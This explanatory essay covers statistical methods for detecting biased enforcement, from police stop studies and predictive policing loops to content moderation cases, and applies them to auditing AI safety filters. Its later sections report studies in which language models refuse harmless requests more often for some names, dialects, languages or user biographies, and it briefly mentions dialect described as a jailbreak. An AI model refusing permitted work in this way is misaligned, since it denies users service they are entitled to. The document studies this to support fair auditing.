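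The three researchers later joined a larger team that compiled records of about 95 million stops by 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments between 2011 and 2018. Only some of these agencies had records good enough for the threshold test. In six cities, the team estimated thresholds of 10% for white drivers, 5% for Black drivers and 4.6% for Hispanic drivers. After Colorado and Washington legalized recreational marijuana, searches fell for all three groups, and officers searched about a third fewer drivers who turned out to have nothing. But the gap in thresholds remained. An operator that narrows a prohibited category may similarly spare many users a wrong block without making the filter any fairer between groups.

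Gaebler and Goel object that the threshold test depends on the exact shape of the curves in the model, because the data alone can't determine the thresholds. They propose a simpler test, which finds discrimination only if officers search one group more often and those searches turn up contraband less often. Among 56 California agencies that made 2.8 million stops in 2022, the test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test suggested bias against white people, compared with Black people, in about a third of the agencies.

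The simpler test is reliable if one group's share of the people at each risk level steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. This tends to hold when officers can judge both groups about equally well. Simoiu and colleagues had already given an example of what can happen otherwise, in which officers search 71% of "red" drivers with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of "blue" drivers with a hit rate of 44%. The higher search rate and lower hit rate for red drivers both suggest bias against them. But if guilt is easier to recognize among blue drivers, the same figures can result from a search threshold of 30% for red drivers and a lower one, 25%, for blue drivers.

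Filters are likely to have this problem, because a classifier trained mostly on English may judge Hindi questions less accurately. The condition may therefore fail for the groups an auditor most wants to compare.

### Comparing daylight with darkness

Grogger and Ridgeway avoided having to estimate anyone's risk by comparing stops made in daylight, when officers could more easily see the driver, with stops made in darkness. They compared stops at the same hour because the people who drive at midnight differ from those who drive at noon. At 7 p.m., for example, it may be light in June and dark in December. Suppose Black drivers make up 30% of the people stopped at that hour in daylight but 25% in darkness. If the mix of drivers on the road at 7 p.m. is the same in both months, the drop suggests that officers who could see a driver's race were using it to decide whom to stop.

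When Grogger and Ridgeway applied this "veil of darkness" test to evening stops in Oakland, California, they found little evidence of profiling. Police may still have profiled drivers, because the test can miss it. Streetlights let officers see drivers at night, and when Horrace and Rohlin (2016) accounted for streetlight locations in *How Dark is Dark?*, a study of stops in Syracuse, New York, their results shifted toward finding profiling of Black drivers. Drivers who expect profiling may also drive more carefully in daylight, which would reduce the daylight stops that could reveal it.

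A study with data on 95 million police stops compared evenings shortly before and after the clocks changed for daylight saving time. The odds that a stopped driver was Black were about 3% lower after dark for state patrols and 4% lower for city police. If 25% of stopped drivers were Black in daylight, the share after dark would be a little over 24%. The effect is small, but the test measures only the part of any bias that depends on seeing the driver. If a department sent most of its patrols to Black neighborhoods both day and night, the test would not detect it.

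### Records that leave people out

Most of these studies use records of people the police had already stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) showed in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that if the stops were biased, such records can hide bias in how the police then treated those people.

Suppose police encounter 100 aggressive people and 100 restless people from each of two groups, a minority and a majority. They stop everyone from the minority but only the aggressive people from the majority. They use force on 20% of the aggressive people they stop and 10% of the restless people. The records therefore contain 20 uses of force in 100 stops of the majority (20%) and 30 in 200 stops of the minority (15%). The police appear gentler with the minority, even though they used force on more of its members. Adjusting for age or location wouldn't help, because the restless members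 of the majority never entered the records.

Knox and colleagues reanalyzed police stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013. An analysis that assumed the stops were unbiased implied that police had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of racial bias. When Knox and colleagues corrected for biased stops, the estimate rose to about 56,000. The estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory rose from 10% to 39%. These figures depend on an outside estimate of how many stops were discriminatory, and a later *Corrigendum* concerned the values entered for that estimate in one table. The exact numbers are therefore less secure than the argument that biased stops can conceal bias in later police actions.

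Better data would include people the police did not stop. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) uses such data from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Lyft's app recorded the position of 222,838 drivers in Florida every ten seconds, which showed each driver's speed whether or not an officer was watching. The researchers matched over 19 million of these readings to state records of speeding tickets between 2017 and 2020. Police were 24% to 33% more likely to ticket minority drivers than white drivers going the same speed, and the minority drivers paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The groups did not differ in accidents or repeat offenses, which might otherwise have justified stricter treatment.

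The study's comparison included drivers whom police had not stopped, so it avoids the problem Knox and colleagues identified, although Beckwith's news release, *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*, describes the gap in tickets as arising "during a traffic stop". The researchers relied partly on a model that predicted a driver's race from photographs, names and home locations, which must have made some mistakes. The results also may not apply outside Florida or to people who don't drive for Lyft, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute.

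A study of ten cities, *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, found that racial gaps in speeding enforcement did not consistently hurt one group. Both this and the Florida result can hold, because Aggarwal and colleagues compared drivers in the same places, while the gaps in the ten cities partly reflected where police chose to enforce the limit. Areas with 10% of the residents accounted for 56% to 76% of speeding stops. A small change in where police watch can therefore create a large gap between groups, even if officers treat everyone they see alike.

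### How patrols and crime records reinforce each other

Police departments may choose where to patrol based on where they found crime before. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the consequences in 2016 with PredPol, software that predicts where crime will occur. They gave it past crime records from Oakland and used public health surveys to simulate a population of likely drug users. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the predictions diverged far from the simulated rates of drug crime and kept sending police back to the same neighborhoods.

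Ensign and colleagues explained this with an urn of red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The mix of balls represents the police department's belief about where crime happens. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the only police officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that color.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the department never learns this. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting mix and the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

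When the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. With *n*A red balls and *n*B black balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

0.10*n*A / (0.10*n*A + 0.11*n*B).

If the urn is half red, the chance that the next new ball is red is 47.6%, which happens to be area A's true share of crime. But as the share of red balls falls to 47.6%, the officer visits area A less often, and that chance drops to 45.2%. The share keeps falling, and in the long run the officer goes only to area B, although it has only slightly more crime.

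Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with figures from the two parts of Oakland that had the most recorded incidents. Based on the true rates, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to one of them, but in the urn model that share moved toward 100%. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Their correction discards some of the crimes that police find. If officers spend 90% of their days in area A and 10% in area B, they will find more crime in A simply because they are there more often, so the department ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate. Over 1,000 days, officers make 900 visits to A and find 90 crimes, and the department keeps 9. They make 100 visits to B and find 10 crimes, and the department again keeps 9. The recorded counts are now equal, as the crime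 rates are. In simulations with PredPol, the corrected predictions stayed around the true rates, though with a lot of noise. The correction assumes that officers who visit an area discover crime in proportion to how much there is, which may not be true.

A filter can develop the same loop if its operator watches previously flagged accounts more closely and retrains the classifier on what it finds. Suppose Larkfield has 10,000 freelancers and 10,000 pensioners as users, and 1% of each group are trying to commit fraud. Its staff can review 1,000 accounts a month. Because the filter flagged more freelancers last year, the staff review 900 freelancers and 100 pensioners. They find nine cases of fraud among the freelancers and one among the pensioners. If Larkfield trains the classifier on those ten cases and uses it to choose the next accounts, the staff will again review mostly freelancers,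 and the company may never discover that both groups attempt fraud at the same rate.

Larkfield could weight each case by how unlikely its staff were to find it, instead of discarding cases. A freelancer had a 9% chance of review, so each fraud found among freelancers stands for about 11 in the whole group, and the nine found stand for 100. A pensioner had a 1% chance, so the single fraud found stands for 100. The estimates now match, but the one for pensioners is unreliable. Staff could easily have found no fraud among the 100 pensioners, or two, which would have made the estimate zero or 200. Larkfield would do better to reserve part of its review time for accounts chosen at random, regardless of earlier flags.

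### Where a filter differs from a patrol

The urn model exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it uses only past counts for each area, while a classifier also uses the text of the question. Larkfield's filter wouldn't block every freelancer who asked about filing deadlines. The feedback loop would mainly affect ambiguous questions, such as how to record a cash payment, which the classifier might come to allow from pensioners but block from freelancers.

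Hit rates are harder to use with a filter than with traffic stops. A search shows whether a car contains drugs, but someone has to judge whether a blocked question was an attempt at fraud, and a biased reviewer would distort the hit rate. Hits can also be rare. If 2% of a filter's blocks are correct for one group and 1% for another, an auditor would need to review roughly 2,300 blocks from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

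The threshold test doesn't transfer easily either, because it relies on comparing many police departments and a filter usually has one operator. With one department and three groups, the model has nine unknowns but only six measured rates. Larkfield doesn't need to infer its filter's scores, because it can log them all. Its staff can take the questions that scored just above the threshold and compare the share that were harmful in each group, which avoids the averaging that makes the outcome test misleading. If 10% of those from freelancers were harmful and 30% of those from pensioners, the filter would be blocking freelancers on weaker evidence, even though the threshold was the same for both.

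Larkfield can also keep a record of the questions it allowed, which police rarely have for the people they ignored, but it has to use the whole record. Suppose a light first check decides which requests reach the full classifier. An auditor who compared groups only among those requests would make the mistake Knox and colleagues described, because any bias in the first check would already have affected which requests were compared.

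The greatest advantage of testing a filter is that an operator can run the same request again, whereas nobody can repeat a traffic stop with a driver of another race. In police research, *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* comes closest. It followed 54,170 drivers whom officers had recorded as Hispanic in one stop and white in another. But the stops happened at different times and often in different places, and officers were more likely to record a driver as Hispanic in counties with more Hispanic residents. Larkfield can run its own version of the veil-of-darkness test by removing the user's name and country from a question and checking whether the filter's decision changes. It can also use paired prompts, which differ in only one detail.

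Rerunning the last message with a different name works less well for account suspensions, because a suspension may depend on months of earlier conversations and on how closely the operator was watching. For those decisions, an auditor still needs the methods developed for policing, including a random sample of accounts that the operator had no reason to suspect.

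## What content moderation shows about unequal enforcement

Social media platforms were using classifiers to remove posts years before AI companies used them to block answers. Researchers have traced some of the resulting unequal treatment to factors such as who labeled the training examples, which languages the platform could handle and where it set its thresholds.

### Labels that penalized a dialect

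A hate speech classifier learns from posts that people have labeled, so it also learns their mistakes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labeled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A separate model estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In the smaller collection, that likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

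The researchers then trained a classifier on the smaller collection. Among tweets that the workers had not labeled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% versus 87.5%). These figures imply that the workers had labeled nearly nine in ten of the test tweets in that dialect offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging almost all of them. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for Black users.

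Those error rates depend on the workers' labels being correct, which Sap and colleagues doubted. They gave 1,351 tweets to new workers and asked whether each could offend anyone. Workers who saw only the text answered yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who were told the dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some of the bias therefore came from workers who had misread the dialect. But three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

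Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same pattern in all five datasets they tested (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019). The labelers' own views also matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

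These classifiers are now old, and a modern filter may not depend on paid labelers. Anthropic, for example, produces training data from written rules. But whether a person or a model writes the examples, they still reflect assumptions about what a suspicious request sounds like. An operator can repeat the 2019 experiment by having people who know a dialect relabel a sample and counting how many labels change.

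### Commercial services and speech about groups

Five years later, the classifiers companies sold to other businesses still had related problems. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about 5 million queries to five of these services between March and August 2024. Unlike Sap and colleagues, who had studied how a group speaks, they studied speech about groups.

The table compares the services on two of the four collections of text. The first contains longer online comments in which any hostility is explicit, and the second focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. About half the examples in each were hateful, far more than in ordinary traffic.

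| Service | Open hostility: false positive rate | Open hostility: miss rate | Implied hostility: false positive rate | Implied hostility: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (from Google's sister company Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

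Every service missed more hate speech when the hostility was implied. Results for some groups were also worse than the averages. In a third collection, Google's service received 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people and flagged 385 of the 400, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

To find the cause, Hartmann and colleagues swapped the names of majority groups for those of minorities in otherwise identical sentences. Most minority names raised the hate score, though names for Latino people often lowered it. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because sentences mentioning gay people in training data are mostly abusive, so a classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of hate speech. In one dataset, people had labeled 85% of the sentences containing a neutral name for a minority as hate speech.

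Swapping only the group's name didn't expose every problem. Google's service handled text about Muslims badly in the first test but showed no large bias against them in the swaps. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors.

The services also wrongly flagged people who quoted abuse to condemn it or used a slur about themselves, but often missed coded abuse of gay and transgender people. A gay man could therefore have a harmless post about his own life removed while an insult aimed at him stayed up. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

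### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

A company can also treat groups unequally by investing more in one language than in another. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta's Oversight Board asked for an independent investigation, and Meta commissioned one from a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR (2022) interviewed staff and affected users, and examined internal data and individual cases.

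BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. As a result, it also missed more violations in Hebrew, which left people less protected from incitement in that language.

Meta's Arabic classifier probably worked less well on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect, and whose mistakes then became training data. On peak days there were up to ten times as many cases as usual. Each wrong removal could add a "strike" to the user's account, which made later posts harder to find, and the strike stayed if the user didn't appeal.

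A contractor's employee mistakenly added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a blocklist while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, though people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

Other inequalities came from the rules themselves. Meta banned praise of organizations on its list of dangerous groups, which drew on American terrorist designations. The list included Hamas, which governed Gaza, and the rule made no exception for praising it as a government. A Palestinian in Gaza could therefore break the rule by praising the local authorities for repairing a road, while an Israeli could praise a city council for the same work without breaking it.

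BSR called these effects "unintentional bias" and reported no evidence that Meta had meant to harm any group. Human Rights Watch (2022) and other organizations welcomed the investigation but described Meta's actions as "constant and deliberate". BSR relied partly on interviews with Meta's staff, which are weak evidence against intent. But users don't need to prove intent to show that Meta enforced its rules unequally.

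The size of the inequality is less certain. BSR published no error rates and had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts actually broke the rules, so it faced the same comparison-group problem as studies of traffic stops. Its evidence is strongest for findings that don't depend on those rates, such as the missing Hebrew classifier and the blocked hashtag.

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) accepted ten, accepted four in part, promised to study six and declined one, but it did not accept BSR's findings. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier and begun requiring its own experts to approve new blocklist terms. In a final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as complete. One was to send Arabic posts to reviewers who understand the dialect, which Meta's system began doing in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis.

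Meta dropped two of the remaining proposals, citing other priorities. One was to give users more specific reasons for strikes. The other was to track hate speech by the group it attacks, which would have helped show whether Meta protects some groups less than others. Meta was also still building a system to count the posts it removes under its own rules at a government's request.

### A lower threshold for one territory

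In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and war began in Gaza, Meta deliberately moderated Instagram comments more strictly in some places than in others. It normally hid a comment when its classifier gave at least an 80% probability that the comment was hostile. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories alone. Meta would then have hidden a comment with a score of 30% if someone in Ramallah had written it, but not if someone in Tel Aviv had.

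Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports Meta's explanation that more of the comments from Palestinian areas broke its rules. A higher violation rate could in principle justify a lower threshold, because a classifier's score reflects how common violations were in its training data. Where violations are more common than in that data, a comment may be more likely to break the rules than its score suggests.

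A score of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3. If the classifier was equally accurate everywhere, the lower threshold in the Palestinian territories would require the same strength of evidence as the higher one in neighboring places only if violations were about twice as common in the territories. Meta would need reviewers who know the dialect to measure this, because the classifier's own counts would repeat its errors. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that Meta's tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic.

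Even if the ratio was right, harmless commenters would have lost more comments because of what their neighbors wrote. Temporary measures can also last. Meta lowered other removal thresholds because of the war, and the Oversight Board noted that Meta had not restored them by December 11, 2023.

### What users reported losing

Researchers outside a platform usually can't see its removal records, but they can ask users. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 American adults whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. They recruited extra people from minorities and extra conservatives.

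| Group | Lost content | Comparison group | Lost an account | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 46% | 26% of cisgender people | 19% | 10% of cisgender people |
| Conservatives | 34% | 25% of moderates | 21% | 10% of moderates |
| Black people | No clear difference | White people | 16% | 10% of white people |

These differences persisted when Haimson and colleagues controlled for age, income, education and other characteristics. Judged by these numbers alone, conservatives had almost as strong a case as transgender people that moderation was unequal. In a second survey, the researchers asked people in the three groups what platforms had removed.

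Fourteen of 70 conservatives described posts that the researchers judged clearly false, many of them about Covid-19. Fourteen of 66 transgender participants had material removed as "adult" although it seemed to follow the platform's rules. One of them had shared a link on Facebook to an educational blog about surgery, a context in which Facebook allowed nudity. Eleven of 100 Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with one of the conservatives.

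Haimson and colleagues concluded that platforms had mostly removed conservatives' posts for breaking the rules, while many of the other removals were mistakes or borderline cases. The evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers never saw most of the posts and relied on the users' descriptions. All four researchers said they were politically liberal, and they decided which posts counted as false. A stronger study would have had people of different politics judge the original posts without knowing who wrote them.

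### When neutral rules produce unequal sanctions

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, addressed part of that weakness. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024), pro-Trump users were 4.4 times as likely as pro-Biden users to be suspended. They had also shared many more links to untrustworthy news sites. This held when a politically balanced group rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did. The researchers found similar differences in sharing in other data covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

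A neutral rule can produce very unequal results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conservatives and 50 of 1,000 liberals regularly share false stories, and a platform suspends 40% of such users in each group. It will suspend 80 conservatives and 20 liberals without favoring either group.

But a biased platform could produce the same ratio. If 100 conservatives and 50 liberals shared false stories, and the platform suspended 80% of the conservatives and 40% of the liberals, it would again suspend 80 and 20. Mosleh and colleagues showed that unequal suspensions don't prove bias. They did not show that Twitter treated similar behavior equally, which would require comparing conservatives and liberals who had shared similar material.

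Even if one group breaks a rule more often, that doesn't justify the rule itself. A government could ban a type of protest that only its opponents use and then enforce the ban evenly. For a rule against false news, critics can ask who decides what is false. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided relying on professional fact-checkers by using Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) that relies on agreement among a diverse group of users. These users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. That makes bias among fact-checkers a less likely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't settle whether a platform should suspend people for such posts.

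Meta could not excuse the blocked hashtag by arguing that some groups break the rules more often, because people posting about a mosque had broken no rule. The same argument can't excuse a service that raises a sentence's score when only the group's name has changed. It would hold for the dialect results only if tweets in African American English were more toxic on average. Sap and colleagues assumed they were not, but acknowledged that they hadn't tested this.

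### Why platforms remove too much

Platforms also have a financial reason to remove lawful posts. The law may punish them for leaving up an illegal post but seldom for taking down a legal one. Balkinization's *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019) calls the result a "rational bias towards over-removal". Techdirt's *Lessons From Making Internet Companies Liable For User's Speech* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who expected more wrongful removals under laws such as Germany's NetzDG, which allows fines of up to €50 million.

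Suppose leaving up an illegal post costs a platform *L* on average, wrongly removing a legal one costs it *W*, and *q* is the chance that a particular post is illegal. The platform saves money by removing the post whenever

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*W*,

which means when *q* is above *W*/(*L* + *W*). If *L* is €1,000 and *W* is €10, the platform should remove anything with more than about a 1% chance of being illegal. If wrong removals cost it €250, perhaps because users could claim compensation, the cutoff would rise to 20%.

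This incentive affects some groups more than others even if the platform has no view about any of them. Suppose that at the 20% cutoff a classifier wrongly removes 2 of every 1,000 harmless posts in a standard language and 10 of every 1,000 in a dialect it handles poorly. At the 1% cutoff it might remove 30 and 150. The dialect's speakers are five times as likely to lose a harmless post at either cutoff, but the gap grows from 8 posts per 1,000 to 120. Mistakes also matter more to the company when they affect a celebrity who can embarrass it, which may be one reason Meta gave some prominent accounts extra review under a program called cross-check.

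Most evidence of over-removal comes from copyright. A list of studies from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) suggests this is because far more data exist on copyright takedowns than on other kinds. It is therefore less certain how much the incentive affects other speech.

### What carries over to AI filters

Some of this evidence applies directly to AI. OpenAI's moderation service, one of the five that Hartmann and colleagues tested, was also the hate speech filter for ChatGPT. Filters for other harms can make similar mistakes. A biology classifier may learn to treat the word "virus" as a sign of harm, as a hate speech classifier does with "gay", and this would affect nurses more than novelists because nurses use the word more often. An operator that builds a classifier for some languages first could enforce its rules unequally across languages, as Meta did with Arabic and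 Hebrew. If the operator also suspends accounts after repeated blocks, wrong blocks can accumulate as Meta's strikes did.

AI companies also share content platforms' incentive to block too much, and it may be stronger for them. A company can expect lawsuits and bad press if its model helps someone commit a serious crime, but when it wrongly blocks a request, it usually loses only a little goodwill or an occasional subscriber.

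The main difference between moderating posts and filtering a chatbot's answers is that usually only one user sees each answer. Users reported the #AlAqsa block on May 11, 2021, and Meta published an explanation the next day. If an AI filter blocked questions about Al-Aqsa Mosque, each user would see only their own refusal and couldn't check whether other people had received an answer.

Outside researchers also lose evidence. Mosleh and colleagues could compare suspended users with others because tweets were public. With an AI filter, only the operator knows what blocked users asked and which similar questions the AI answered. A survey like the one by Haimson and colleagues could still find refusals that people remember, but not answers that a filter had weakened without their knowledge. Harmful requests that the filter misses are also harder to detect. People who receive abuse on social media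 can report it, while the victim of a fraud that an AI helped to plan may never learn that a model was involved.

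## Auditing an AI filter for unequal blocking

An auditor can test a filter for unequal blocking by sending it pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. Published audits contain mistakes at almost every step of this method.

### Choose the inequality to test

An auditor should first decide which inequality to look for, because a test for one can miss another. A filter may react to who is asking, for example by blocking a tax question signed with a Nigerian name. It may react to the people a request is about, as when a model writes an insulting joke about the French but not about Mexicans, or refuses to criticize particular leaders. Or it may allow a question in English but block it in Hindi.

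The detail the auditor changes must not affect whether the request deserves an answer. Larkfield's tax assistant could reasonably treat a Canadian and a Nigerian differently if different tax treaties apply to them, and a chatbot may reasonably be stricter with a 14-year-old. The auditor should also write down the groups and the main comparison in advance, since anyone who chooses them afterwards can pick whichever show the largest gap.

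### Build pairs that differ in one detail

Suppose Larkfield wants to know whether its filter blocks people with Nigerian names more often than people with British names. Its staff write 1,000 questions and send each one twice, once signed with a Nigerian name and once with a British name.

Auditors need several names per group, because a model may react to one particular name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit in which 24 model configurations rated patients' pain in 50 cases written by clinicians. No racial or sex difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In a separate round with four open-weight models, the one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name. The audit measured pain ratings rather than blocking, but a filter could also react to a single name.

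Everything else in the pair has to match, including the spacing. In tests reported in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 refused 44% of requests that contained forty digits separated by spaces, and none when the same digits had no spaces. A template that added stray spaces around one group's names could produce a gap in refusal rates that the names did not cause.

Extra text can also raise or lower the refusal rate. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 13% of a set of harmless but violent-sounding German prompts, and 54% of the same prompts after a prefix about a supreme court. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8% of requests to divide rewards between groups when it had no assigned personality, and about 2% when it had either of two assigned personalities. An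 auditor who describes the user should therefore compare that description with another of the same length, rather than with no description.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open-weight models to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen 3 never refused. Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white.

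Haq and Saldías also concluded that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that almost eliminates refusals. But their dialect prompts lacked a biography too, so dialect wasn't the only difference. Among the prompts without a biography, Gemma evaded 116 in African American English and 95 in standard English, which doesn't suggest that dialect reduced refusals. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses they counted as refusals were outright policy blocks. In most of the rest, the model evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, so the biography may have made the task unclear. Black users still got worse service, but a safety filter may not have been the cause.

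### Be wary of invented users

Two older studies show that user biographies can reveal unequal refusals but can also mislead auditors. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a self-introduction that ChatGPT had written for an imaginary user. When asked for a conservative argument, the model refused conservative users 44% of the time and liberal users 76%. When asked for a liberal argument, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. It also tended to treat fans of football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives.

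GPT-3.5 also refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups, when they asked for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests. This finding is weaker because each group had only five introductions, and Li and colleagues found that refusals of restricted requests differed significantly between two sets written for the same racial group. Some of the gap between groups could therefore have come from the particular people ChatGPT invented. Refusals of political requests did not differ significantly between sets.

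Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education and poor English, and 3.6% without a biography. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's news release, *Study*, said that "the models" refused such users more often, but the paper's figures show this only for Claude. GPT-4 refused 0.03% of the questions for these users and 0.19% without a biography, and Llama 3 refused 1.83% and 1.95%.

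Comparing users with each other gives better evidence than comparing them with the no-biography case, which has the weakness already described. Claude refused to answer questions on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy for less educated Iranian and Russian users, although it answered the same questions correctly for others. Both studies tested models that companies have long since replaced, so they are useful for their methods but not as a guide to current filters.

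Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that generated biographies can be caricatures. Larkfield could avoid this by using real details, such as a sentence about a person's job, from dozens of consenting users in each group.

### Label the prompts and measure both errors

Next, Larkfield's tax experts should label each question as legitimate or harmful before anyone adds the names, so that a name can't influence the label. The auditor then compares the two groups' false positive rates on the legitimate questions and their miss rates on the harmful ones. This avoids the main weakness of the outcome test used in policing, because both groups ask the same questions.

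A raw refusal rate doesn't separate the two errors, refusing harmless prompts and answering hostile ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of hostile prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the test prompts about Jews are hostile and 20% of those about Buddhists are, the model will refuse 74% of the first set and 26% of the second, solely because the sets contain different shares of hostile prompts.

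Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, corrected for this by giving every group the same mix. For a group *C*, their adjusted refusal rate is

P(refusal | *C*, harmless) × P(harmless) + P(refusal | *C*, hostile) × P(hostile),

where the shares of harmless and hostile prompts come from the whole test. In the example, both groups would have the same adjusted rate. Their audit covered 21 open-weight models and over 7 million responses. Across these models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving harmful answers to harmful ones.

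| Model | Harmful prompts given a harmful answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

These models differ in how well they tell harmless prompts from harmful ones, not only in how cautious they are. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both.

How the prompts are labeled also determines what a gap in refusal rates means. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 hostile templates, such as a request for an essay on why a group's members shouldn't hold important jobs, and filled in each one with 41 different groups. They sent the 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested Gemini with and without Google's adjustable safety filter. Since every prompt was hostile, a refusal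 was the right response, and a group with fewer refusals was getting less protection.

Among nationalities, requests about Mexicans had one of the three highest refusal rates in every model, while those about Americans, Canadians and the French had the lowest. Among religious groups, the models refused hostile requests about Jews and Muslims most often and those about Taoists least often. All the models except GPT-4o refused such requests about transgender people more often than those about men or women. Gemini showed the same general pattern with its extra safety filter on or off, so the filter did not remove the inequality.

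Al Hasan and Biswas's table mostly contradicts their claim that models protect disabled people much less than racial and religious groups. Airavata gave harmful answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, its worst result for any group. But DeepSeek-R1-7B did so for only 0.05% of these prompts, its best result, and no other model clearly did worst on this group. An auditor should report each model separately, because an average or a striking example from one model can look like a general pattern.

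### Test languages in both directions

Models can refuse prompts more or less often in English than in other languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared English with Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. In all 20 comparisons on harmless prompts, models refused more often in the Indian language. On harmful prompts, only half of the 20 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the direction varied.

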